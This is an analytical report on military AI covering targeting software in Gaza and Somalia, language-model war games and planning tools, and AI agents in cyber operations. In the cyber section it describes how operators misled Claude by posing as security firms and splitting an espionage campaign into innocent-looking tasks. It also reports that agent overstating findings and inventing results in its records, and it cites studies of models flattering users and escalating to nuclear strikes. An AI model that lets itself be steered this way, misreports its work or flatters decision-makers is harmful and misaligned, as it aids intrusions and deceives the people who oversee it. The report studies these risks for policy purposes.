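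A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, which the NZ Herald reprinted, describes more varied practice. Its sources said analysts originally needed two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that the army cut this to one at the start of the war. Vetting a target took from three minutes to five hours. But one soldier said poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction, and another source said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male. Senior commanders could not tell from their reports whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source.

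The Post also describes a cut-off for civilian presence. To plan strikes on about 50 buildings, one unit used the number of phones connecting to a nearby cell tower to estimate how many people remained in a district, then divided that estimate by the normal population. If the result was 25 percent or less, the display turned green and the case could go to a commander. Suppose 1,000 people normally live in a district and the software counts 200 phones. The result is 20 percent and the display turns green. If another 200 people are there without a working phone, many of them children, the true figure is 40 percent. Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

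The IDF and the officers agree on more than the denials suggest. The IDF had already acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to a magazine article in the AI Incident Database. According to Country News, it also acknowledged that its rules of engagement, the orders on when and how forces may attack, changed after 7 October, but maintained that its conduct remained lawful. The main dispute is whether officers treated Lavender's output as a target list and how much they checked it. The IDF describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did, so the directives may have required an independent examination that some units rarely carried out.

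The 20-second vetting time comes from one officer, and the range of times in the Post suggests that it represents the whole war poorly. The Post's sources support the claim that checks became weaker, but most are anonymous, and some may also have spoken to +972 Magazine. Outsiders cannot verify the 37,000 names or the error rate, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully assess the reports without access to the systems.

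### Whether the rules or the software explain the deaths

The rules of engagement seem to have mattered a great deal, since the military loosened them about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports that the military leadership issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October that let officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each airstrike. An order the next evening limited the number of civilians endangered to 500 a day, and the command removed that limit two days later, according to Ynetnews. Military sources described the limit as a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a professor at West Point, argued that officers might have read it as a quota.

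People also decided to attack junior suspects at home with their families, and to use unguided bombs to save expensive ones. One of +972 Magazine's sources said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. If so, much of the bombing happened before the army approved Lavender's lists for general use, and it ended while the software was still available.

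But a force can make little use of permission to attack every junior member of Hamas if it doesn't know who they are, and B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war. According to Just Security, Israel ran out of targets in earlier wars but attacked about 25,000 in roughly the first two months of this one, more than four times as many as in previous wars in Gaza. The Post's sources say that Gospel refilled the target list when it ran low. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza before the software was introduced, and that the software generated 100 a day.

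The effects of the rules and the software multiply. If officers may accept up to 20 civilian deaths per target, lengthening the list from 100 names to 1,000 raises the maximum permitted deaths from 2,000 to 20,000. The rules probably explain most of the harm the IDF accepted in each strike, while the software helps explain how the IDF could keep finding targets.

Nobody knows what the IDF would have done without the software. It might have made fewer strikes once its target list ran out, or it might have bombed less selectively. One source thought it more ethical to strike the junior targets than to destroy tower blocks for deterrence, as the army did.

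A longer review of each file would not have changed the limit of 20 or the definition of an operative, so oversight also has to cover the people who set them. A force could record who changed a cut-off, when, and how many names the change added, then check a random sample of the new names before anyone acts on them. In the invented territory, staff would notice the problem even if they were rushed, because a sample of 100 names from the last batch would contain about 75 civilians.

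### Evidence on civilian harm

Advocates expect AI support to reduce civilian harm by making targeting more accurate. The IDF told the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage", but its statement included no figures. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser who thinks Western forces should adopt AI, told the newspaper that AI had transformed the pace of targeting but not, in his view, the quality.

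The Somalia analysis that Shabibi published with Airwars in November 2026 is the most direct attempt to check this expectation against casualty records. It compares the two years before American special forces in Somalia received Maven's computer-vision models, in December 2017, with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts used to calculate the deaths per strike below.

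| Airwars' records for Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the 54 additional civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the additional deaths and the higher rate for about 19.

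The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. If the fractions mean 9 of 64 strikes and 32 of 153, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 18.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the standard for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. These changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any AI.

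Maven may also have played little part in many of the strikes. Which ones it supported is classified, and Katrina Manson has said that analysts in Somalia quickly abandoned the first algorithms. The comparison may therefore mainly reflect the change in rules. It gives no sign that AI reduced harm, but it can't show that AI increased harm or rule out that deaths would have been even higher without AI.

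Better detection can lead to more casualties. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but treating it as hostile was a separate judgement.

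Official casualty figures are incomplete. After a strike near the Somali town of El Buur in April 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child had died, the first civilian deaths it had confirmed in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2019). A Pentagon inquiry found that the troops had followed standard procedures, The Intercept (2023) reports. If that finding is right, the fault may lie in the procedures, and a review that only checks compliance would miss it.

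### Data for a fair comparison

A fair comparison would first require knowing which strikes used AI and at which step. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) notes that the group has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and that none examined the technology used in choosing the target. The armed forces should be able to record this information, because the NGA already puts a standard label on AI-generated intelligence products, and that label could be carried through to the record of each strike.

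The comparison also has to hold the rules constant. If some units received the software months before others, researchers could compare units with and without it over the same period, provided both groups had the same cut-offs, limits on civilian deaths and approval levels. They would also need to match strikes by type of target and surroundings, since striking a radar in the desert carries very different risks from striking a flat in a city.

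A study would need about 900 strikes with AI and 900 without to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the share of strikes that harm civilians fell from 20 to 15 percent. Somalia had only 217 strikes in all. The Iran campaign was large enough, but Hudson (2026) reports in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of its 13,500 strikes, which leaves few strikes without AI for comparison.

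Somebody must also count deaths the same way in both groups, preferably without knowing which strikes used AI. American reporting has instead become less transparent. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) notes that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025. The US military has also failed to account for dozens of victims from that year, according to *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026).

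Researchers would have to report total deaths as well as deaths per strike. If software reduced deaths per strike by a fifth but doubled the number of strikes, total deaths would rise by 60 percent. Supporters such as Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America argue that finding targets faster shortens wars and so saves lives. In this example, total deaths would fall only if the faster campaign ended the war in less than five-eighths of the time.

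## AI advice in campaign planning and crisis decisions

Evidence can settle whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, but it usually can't settle which plan a commander should choose, because the best plan depends on how the enemy will react and which losses are worth accepting. Military staffs therefore prepare several courses of action, or alternative outlines of what the force might do, and the commander picks one or asks for more. When software drafts the outlines, the commander can check every distance and fuel figure in them and still not know whether the software left out a better plan.

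### How drafted options steer a choice

Suppose a commander whose port is under missile fire asks AI software for courses of action. The software proposes an air campaign against the launchers, a raid on their ammunition depot, and a combination of the two. It doesn't suggest moving supplies through another port, perhaps because the commander mentioned only the launchers. The commander is free to choose among the options, but all of them are attacks.

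Ranking the options requires a judgement about what matters. Suppose one plan would destroy 40 targets with an expected loss of one aircraft, and another would destroy 34 with an expected loss of 0.2 aircraft. If the software counts an aircraft as worth 5 targets, the plans score 35 and 33, so the first ranks higher. If it counts an aircraft as worth 10, they score 30 and 32, so the second ranks higher. The commander ought to set an aircraft's value in this calculation, but a programmer may have chosen it long before the war.

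The way a risk is described also affects decisions. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Seventy-two percent chose the safer programme when told it would save 200 people, but only 22 percent did when told that 400 people would die under it. A drafted plan might similarly present the same risk as an 80 percent chance of keeping the port open or a 20 percent chance of losing it, and showing both wordings would take little effort.

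Software may also recommend the plan the commander already seems to want. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that five AI assistants tended to fit their answers to the user's stated views. People who rated the answers sometimes preferred a well-written flattering one to a correct one, and companies use such ratings to train models.

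A trial at the US Army's Command and General Staff College showed a similar bias. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes how a staff there used a language model to judge the outcome of each turn in a war game. When the prompt listed every friendly action in detail, the results consistently favoured friendly forces, and the staff often had to correct them. For the next plan, they ran two copies of the model in parallel, and the copy that received only the main effort and key tasks gave results they found far more realistic. The model may have been flattering the staff, or it may have given more weight to whatever the prompt described at length. Either way, planners who describe their own side fully and the enemy briefly may get results that reinforce their own optimism. This was a single exercise, though, and the staff judged realism by what seemed plausible to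 them.

In the same trial, the model also helped the planners find a mistake of their own. It estimated that a battalion attacking a larger enemy force would keep 75 percent of its combat power, which the staff thought too high. When they asked for its reasoning, they found that the estimate assumed fully available artillery and air support, while they had unconsciously assumed that both would be weak. With both set to weak, the estimate fell to 55 percent. The rerun showed that the estimate followed from the inputs, but it could not show what would happen in a real battle.

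Feedback on a campaign plan may take months, if it comes at all, and nobody sees how the rejected plan would have gone. A victory may owe more to the enemy's weakness than to the plan. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies a related problem in a game where people command with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. As its title indicates, people are biased about where an error came from when feedback is delayed. A commander who misjudges the source of an error may lose trust in the wrong adviser.

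Researchers have no answer key for military plans, so they have to measure quality by opinion. In *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016), nine officers graded plans for five brigade attacks. The experimenters disguised some computer-aided plans as human work so that their origin would not affect the grades. A commander could take a similar precaution by having a few planners sketch options before they see the software's drafts.

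### Language models as national leaders

Much of the evidence on AI and crisis decisions comes from war games in which language models play governments. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) established the format. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each played an invented country for 14 turns, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, running each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations. Each action scored between −2 for de-escalation and 60 for a nuclear strike, and a country's score for a turn was the sum of its actions' scores.

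All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 turns. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which, unlike commercial models, had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, chose nuclear strikes in about 7 percent of its actions.

The average scores reflect how many actions a player took as well as how dangerous those actions were. In the situation with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5 scored 20.9 and GPT-4-Base 19.1, although GPT-3.5 chose nuclear strikes in only 0.2 percent of its actions. GPT-3.5 scored higher partly because it took about twice as many actions.

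In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts and models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same fictional crisis, in which Chinese militia boats confront an American carrier group near Taiwan. The experts and the models had to recommend rules of engagement to the president. They agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models were more or less aggressive depending on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or state the team's decision directly.

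Those models are long out of date. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move, then chose a public signal and a private action. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but gave the models only verbal descriptions.

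At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Threats of strategic nuclear attack, aimed at the enemy's homeland, occurred in 76 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower step, and a game feature that simulates accidents raised the action to the maximum.

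GPT-5.2 won more often and escalated further in scenarios with a deadline. Excluding games against itself, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its median peak escalation level per game rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 (beyond a threat of strategic attack). Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. However, the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

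Small changes to the instructions can also make models escalate much less. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times. Adding a request to think about de-escalation before acting, in fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 2.76. Lowering the setting that controls randomness in the output cut it to 3.33. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature, but they did not measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their aims. The large effect of so few words also suggests that a careless sentence may make a model more aggressive, so anyone who relies on such advice should be able to see the prompt.

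The aims given to the players may matter even more. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves, and they avoided war. They avoided it again after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

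League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's players, theirs started without assigned goals and had no menu of actions, so League and Dawson can't say which difference mattered. But if assigned goals trigger escalation, the finding is hardly reassuring for military use, because planning staffs almost always work towards objectives set by someone else.

### From playing a leader to advising one

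Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They suspect that models escalate because public writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly finds that such abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation.

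In these games, a model that plays a leader carries out its own choice, while a commander can reject a model's advice, ask for another option or wait. This difference is a strong objection to using the games to predict wars. Rivera and colleagues accepted that models were more likely to be used for advice and that this seemed safer. However, they warned that people might come to carry out the proposals with little thought, which would leave the model in charge in practice. Judging that risk requires evidence of what models recommend when asked for advice and what people do with the recommendations.

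In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models from American and Chinese companies, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios. They varied the country being advised and the wording, and gave each prompt to each model five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose between no escalation and the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force.

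Under 2 percent of each model's answers recommended using nuclear weapons. The share recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

Payne's 95 percent is far higher than these rates in good part because it counts whole games, which averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 31 decisions. If every decision independently carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it. Reaching 95 percent would require a chance of about 9 percent per decision. The rest of the gap may come from playing against an opponent, with something to win and sometimes a deadline.

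For someone taking advice, inconsistent answers are at least as worrying. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did so on 42 percent. A commander who asks once sees a single confident recommendation and no sign that another run might have given a different one. Running the request several times would reveal the disagreement, but agreement wouldn't prove the advice good. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often.

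The answers also depended on the country. Averaged across models, 31 percent of answers recommended a nuclear option when the country was North Korea and 10 percent when it was the United States. Some of this difference may be justified, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, and the models often referred to them. When the prompt included added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, the rate rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. The order of the options also affected the answers to some questions. In two-option questions about arms control, Llama picked whichever option came second 65 percent of the time.

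Limiting models to fixed options also hid some of the advice they would have given. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" in a small follow-up, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In all 14, the models proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original options, cooperate or refuse, had excluded. A planning tool with fixed options could exclude a compromise in the same way.

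Evidence on what people do with such advice is much thinner. In *Artificial Instinct*, Jaffer and Jones (2024) gave the same Taiwan crisis scenario to a team of people and to GPT-4, each acting as a committee of senior American officials. GPT-4 raised options the team had missed, and the participants said they would often have adopted them if someone had suggested them. This supports the claim that AI can widen a discussion. It also suggests that people would readily accept an AI's ideas, though the participants were describing what they would have done and did not act on AI advice during the exercise.

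The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which NATO defence attachés played against a Russian side run by an AI system. The game tested whether the AI could play Russia credibly and did not evaluate the attachés' decisions. Other experiments with people concern targets rather than plans. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), for example, uses a replica of a military targeting system. Jensen and colleagues list the effect of models' tendencies on human decisions as future work.

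A direct test would give many staffs the same crisis and randomly assign each a cautious AI adviser, an aggressive one, or no AI adviser. Final plans that differed in the same direction as the advice would show that the tendencies found in the simulations affect human decisions, while plans that barely differed would show that staff review works better than critics fear.

### Where planning software can help

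The US Air Force has tested software against human planners in a series of experiments called DASH. ExecutiveGov reports that in one experiment, people took an average of 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. The officer in charge said AI dramatically reduced the time and improved the solutions. ExecutiveGov also reports that in an earlier experiment on matching weapons to targets, software made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions.

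More options do not necessarily give a commander more choice. If a staff produces three options and software produces 90, the commander will probably read only the top few, so the ranking determines which plans get considered. It is also easier to judge whether a plan is viable than whether it is wise. Experts can agree that an aircraft has the range to reach a target without agreeing that attacking it would help to end the war.

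The case for AI is strongest where planning consists mostly of questions with checkable answers. The 72-hour air tasking cycle for planning a day's flights contains many of them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco go through its stages to show where software could help:

| Stage | Hours before the flying day | What planners produce | What software could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting aims | 72 to 60 | The air commander's directive | Outside the proposal |
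| Choosing targets | 60 to 36 | One ranked target list | Keep the same current list at every headquarters |
| Assigning weapons and aircraft | 48 to 18 | A master plan for the day's attacks | Gather data on weapons, crews and fuel, and schedule the flights |
| Writing orders | 18 to 12 | Detailed orders for each flight | Draft the orders, with separate versions for allies |

The target list closes 36 hours before the flying day begins. Replacing many targets after that is very difficult because moving one aircraft can mean changing its escort, its refuelling tanker and the other missions that tanker supports. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks was frustrated that it took three or four days to hit a couple of dozen existing targets that had become urgent. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to cut the scheduling step from 12–18 hours to a few hours, including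 human review.

A shared system might also prevent some wrongful strikes. Headquarters now often work from separate copies of the same spreadsheet. If new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy may still send an aircraft to attack it.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make a similar case for ammunition supply. Faster targeting makes artillery units run out of shells sooner, and software could help by forecasting their needs, tracking stocks and producing delivery plans in minutes. Planners could use the time saved to compare more alternatives or to move faster.

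People can check much of this work before anyone acts on it. For example, a program that has a squadron's records can detect when a schedule sends two pilots to fire a missile they aren't qualified to use. Those records often exist only in the squadron's own files, so Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider access to data a bigger obstacle than writing the software. They also warn that leaders impressed by the software may cut the time and staff that difficult judgements still need.

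### Planning agents and the nuclear commitment

In January the Department of War (2026), as the US administration now calls the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy that promotes AI agents as well as tools that give single recommendations. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, lists the strategy's seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. Each project has one accountable leader and an aggressive timetable.

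An agent can gather data, draft a plan, simulate the enemy's response and revise the plan before an officer sees anything. In the port example, it might drop the alternative supply route after wrongly assuming in a simulation that the second port was closed. The officer would receive a polished plan without learning that the route had been an option. To review such work, officers would need the final draft and a record of which options the agent rejected and why.

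On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it did not define human control or provide a way to verify it. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues still counted the United States and China among the seven nuclear-armed states that had made such a commitment in some form, along with Russia, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. Their count did not include Israel or North Korea.

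The commitment rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but it allows AI to prepare everything a leader sees before deciding. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that even systems seemingly unrelated to nuclear weapons, such as Maven's vision models or language models used for mission analysis, can amplify other influences on nuclear decisions. A model might overstate the threat to a country's survival in a routine summary, and a leader could then base a fully human decision on that error.

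Supporters of a limited role for AI accept the same line. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good, but he wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how conflicts might escalate. This is safer in peacetime, when analysts can repeat a simulation under different assumptions and argue about the results for weeks. In a crisis, officials may have time for only one run. Governments could extend the commitment to cover such advice by requiring officials to tell leaders which assessments came from a model and to prepare at least one set of options without it.

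## Cyber operations run by AI agents

In a cyber operation, an AI agent can carry out a plan itself, whereas a planning agent hands its work to an officer, who decides whether anyone acts on it. Rain Liivoja, a law professor, notes in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026) that cyber operations avoid a difficulty that slows AI in physical weapons, which need sensors and moving parts to perceive the world and act on it. An agent that attacks a network works only with software.

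### Stages and approval points

An intrusion runs in stages, from choosing a target to copying, altering or disabling something on its network, usually with stolen passwords and other credentials. A person might approve every move from one stage to the next, or only the choice of target.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of where people approved an AI agent's actions in a cyber operation. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its model Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

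| Stage | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Named the targets |
| Surveying networks | Mapped several targets' systems at once | Gave no step-by-step guidance |
| Finding a way in | Found a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and tested the code | Approved the move to exploitation |
| Moving through the network | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
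| Collecting data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved the final selection |
| Keeping records | Wrote the documentation | Apparently passed access on to other teams |

People therefore made four kinds of decision for each target, but some approvals came late. In one example, the agent had tested its code against the target and confirmed that it worked before anyone approved the exploitation. In another, it had used stolen credentials to enter a database, created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results before a person reviewed anything, so the reviewer could only choose what to keep.

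The human reviews were also short. In the first example, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the second, the agent worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People accounted for about 3 to 5 percent of the time in both examples, well below the 10 to 20 percent of total effort that Anthropic attributes to them across the campaign. Anthropic based its estimate on the volume and pace of requests, which at times reached several a second, and did not publish the calculation.

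The agent often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its claims carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Without a published error rate, outsiders can't tell whether ten minutes was enough.

Anthropic is the only source for most of this. It could see what happened on its own service but not the rest of the operation, and its report contains no technical traces that other researchers could use to check its account. Because the approvals served the spies' purposes, they show that a person can steer an agent with a few decisions but are not evidence that the same few decisions would protect bystanders.

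*AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by July 2026 researchers had found attackers using AI to identify flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions.

### Why review is harder than for a strike

An officer who approves an airstrike knows which step will cause the harm, but in a cyber operation the harmful step may look much like the ones before it. For example, the login that lets an agent read a database may also let it delete the database. The operators of the 2025 campaign exploited this similarity by telling Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and dividing the attack into tasks that each seemed legitimate. A supervisor who sees an agent's actions one at a time could be misled in the same way, even if no one intended it.

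Small risks also add up over many steps. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of affecting a system its orders don't cover. The chance that at least one action affects such a system is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. An officer who inspected any single action would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

Outsiders have little to examine after a cyber operation. After a physical strike, neighbours can film the crater and satellites can photograph it, which is how journalists established much of what happened in Minab. A disabled server may look like an ordinary fault, its owner may keep quiet, and the attacker keeps the operation secret. Even the attacker's own records may be unreliable. In the 2025 campaign, the agent that invented findings also wrote the documentation. To learn from its mistakes, a force would need logs that the agent can't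 edit.

A cyber operation can also spread to systems that nobody chose as targets. On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence officers released NotPetya, a destructive program, through an update to accounting software that many firms in Ukraine used. It copied itself from machine to machine and made their data unusable. It reached the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drugmaker Merck and a hospital group in Pennsylvania. Maersk's chairman said the company had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

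NotPetya contained no AI and needed no further approval after its release. Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine used the accounting software that distributed it, so it was easy to foresee that it could spread abroad. It is unclear whether the officers who released it overlooked this or didn't care.

An officer deciding whether to approve the release of a self-spreading program needs a good estimate of *R*, the average number of other networks that each infected network passes it on to. *R* depends on connections between other people's networks. In a simple model, if *R* is below 1, one accidental infection leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) infections in all, counting the first. That average is 2 if *R* is 0.5 and 10 if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the program may keep spreading until defenders stop it or it runs out of vulnerable machines.

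An agent could be safer than NotPetya if it checked who owned each machine and stopped at the edge of the authorised network. But it chooses its own route, so its designers can't list in advance every system it might touch. Limiting the damage it does may be easier than limiting how far it spreads. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, infected computers in many countries but did physical damage only where it found equipment configured like Iran's.

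### Waiting for approval in defence and offence

Defenders often can't wait for human approval. An agent that detects an intruder can disconnect an infected machine from the network in a moment, but if an officer takes twenty minutes to approve this, the intruder may have moved to another machine by then. If the alarm was false, staff can usually reconnect the machine.

Suppose an AI agent can disconnect a machine when an alarm reports an intruder, and 30 percent of these alarms are correct. If waiting for a person's approval lets a real intruder do 100 units of damage, and a needless disconnection does 10, then acting at once prevents an average of 0.3 × 100 = 30 units of damage per alarm and causes 0.7 × 10 = 7. The agent should act first and report afterwards. But if the machine controls air defences during a raid, a needless disconnection might do 100 units of damage, and acting at once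 would then cause an average of 70 units to prevent 30. A force could let an agent isolate office computers by itself but require a person's approval for the air defence network.

Attackers can usually choose their moment, and spies may stay in a network for months before using their access. The 2025 campaign suggests that review delays them little. Tripling the longest review in the first example, from ten minutes to thirty, would have added only 8 percent to more than four hours of work. Some offensive operations are urgent, such as blinding a radar just before aircraft arrive or using a flaw before the owner repairs it. But planners know about an air raid in advance and can set limits on the operation then.

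For oversight, it matters more whose system an agent changes and whether anyone can undo the change than whether the operation is called defensive. An agent that disables an attacker's server to protect its own network is acting on someone else's machine, possibly one that the attacker hijacked from an innocent owner.

### What the US military has disclosed

American officials describe their current agents as closely supervised. In August 2026 Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said that people were responsible for all risk and that the Army had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf" (DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*). The Army is considering changes. According to Breaking Defense, Eubank said the command's biggest lesson was the need to settle who accepts risk when agents act. DefenseScoop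 reports that Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, described a project in which detection agents would respond alongside a human operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously".

By October, an Army task force had mapped out a Cyber Protection Team made up entirely of AI agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Cyber Protection Teams defend military networks, and if every agent on a team runs on the same model, they may all miss the same intruder.

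*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that Army Cyber Command sent to potential contractors about ECHOTRIBBLE, an offensive programme meant to produce agents that "autonomously navigate infrastructures" and identify and neutralise targets. Neutralising could mean disabling a target temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, adds that the software would move from device to device almost like a worm, a self-spreading program such as NotPetya. The command did not answer questions about how it would prevent accidental damage.

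The programme is at an early stage, and it is unclear from the reported details whether a person would approve the final step. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, called the idea "incredibly dangerous". An agent that moved on its own but asked before deleting anything would be much less dangerous than one that also deleted without asking.

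Official plans and budgets suggest that the US military wants to adopt AI agents quickly. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* describes an earlier Army roadmap that aimed for semi-autonomous agents by 2033. US Cyber Command, which directs American military cyber operations, requested $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and $138 million for 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). Its budget documents justify the spending by the need to respond "faster than human operators alone can achieve", which is a much better reason for defensive agents than for offensive ones. The White House strategy of March 2026 promises to adopt agents for both network defence and disruption (Kraprayoon and Ee, *When AI runs the operations*).

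### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

In an armed conflict, the law's main protections for civilians apply to "attacks", which Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines as acts of violence against the adversary. An attacking force must not target civilians or civilian property, must not cause excessive civilian harm and must take precautions. If a cyber operation isn't an attack, most of these rules do not apply, although a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians applies to all military operations.

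Experts and governments disagree about when a cyber operation counts as an attack. Liivoja sets out a range of views, and the table shows how they apply to three possible results of an operation, assuming nobody is hurt.

| What counts as an attack | Owners must replace parts | Computers fail until staff reinstall software | Data are gone but computers work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, death or physical damage | Disputed | No | No |
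| Also a failure that requires new parts | Yes | No | No |
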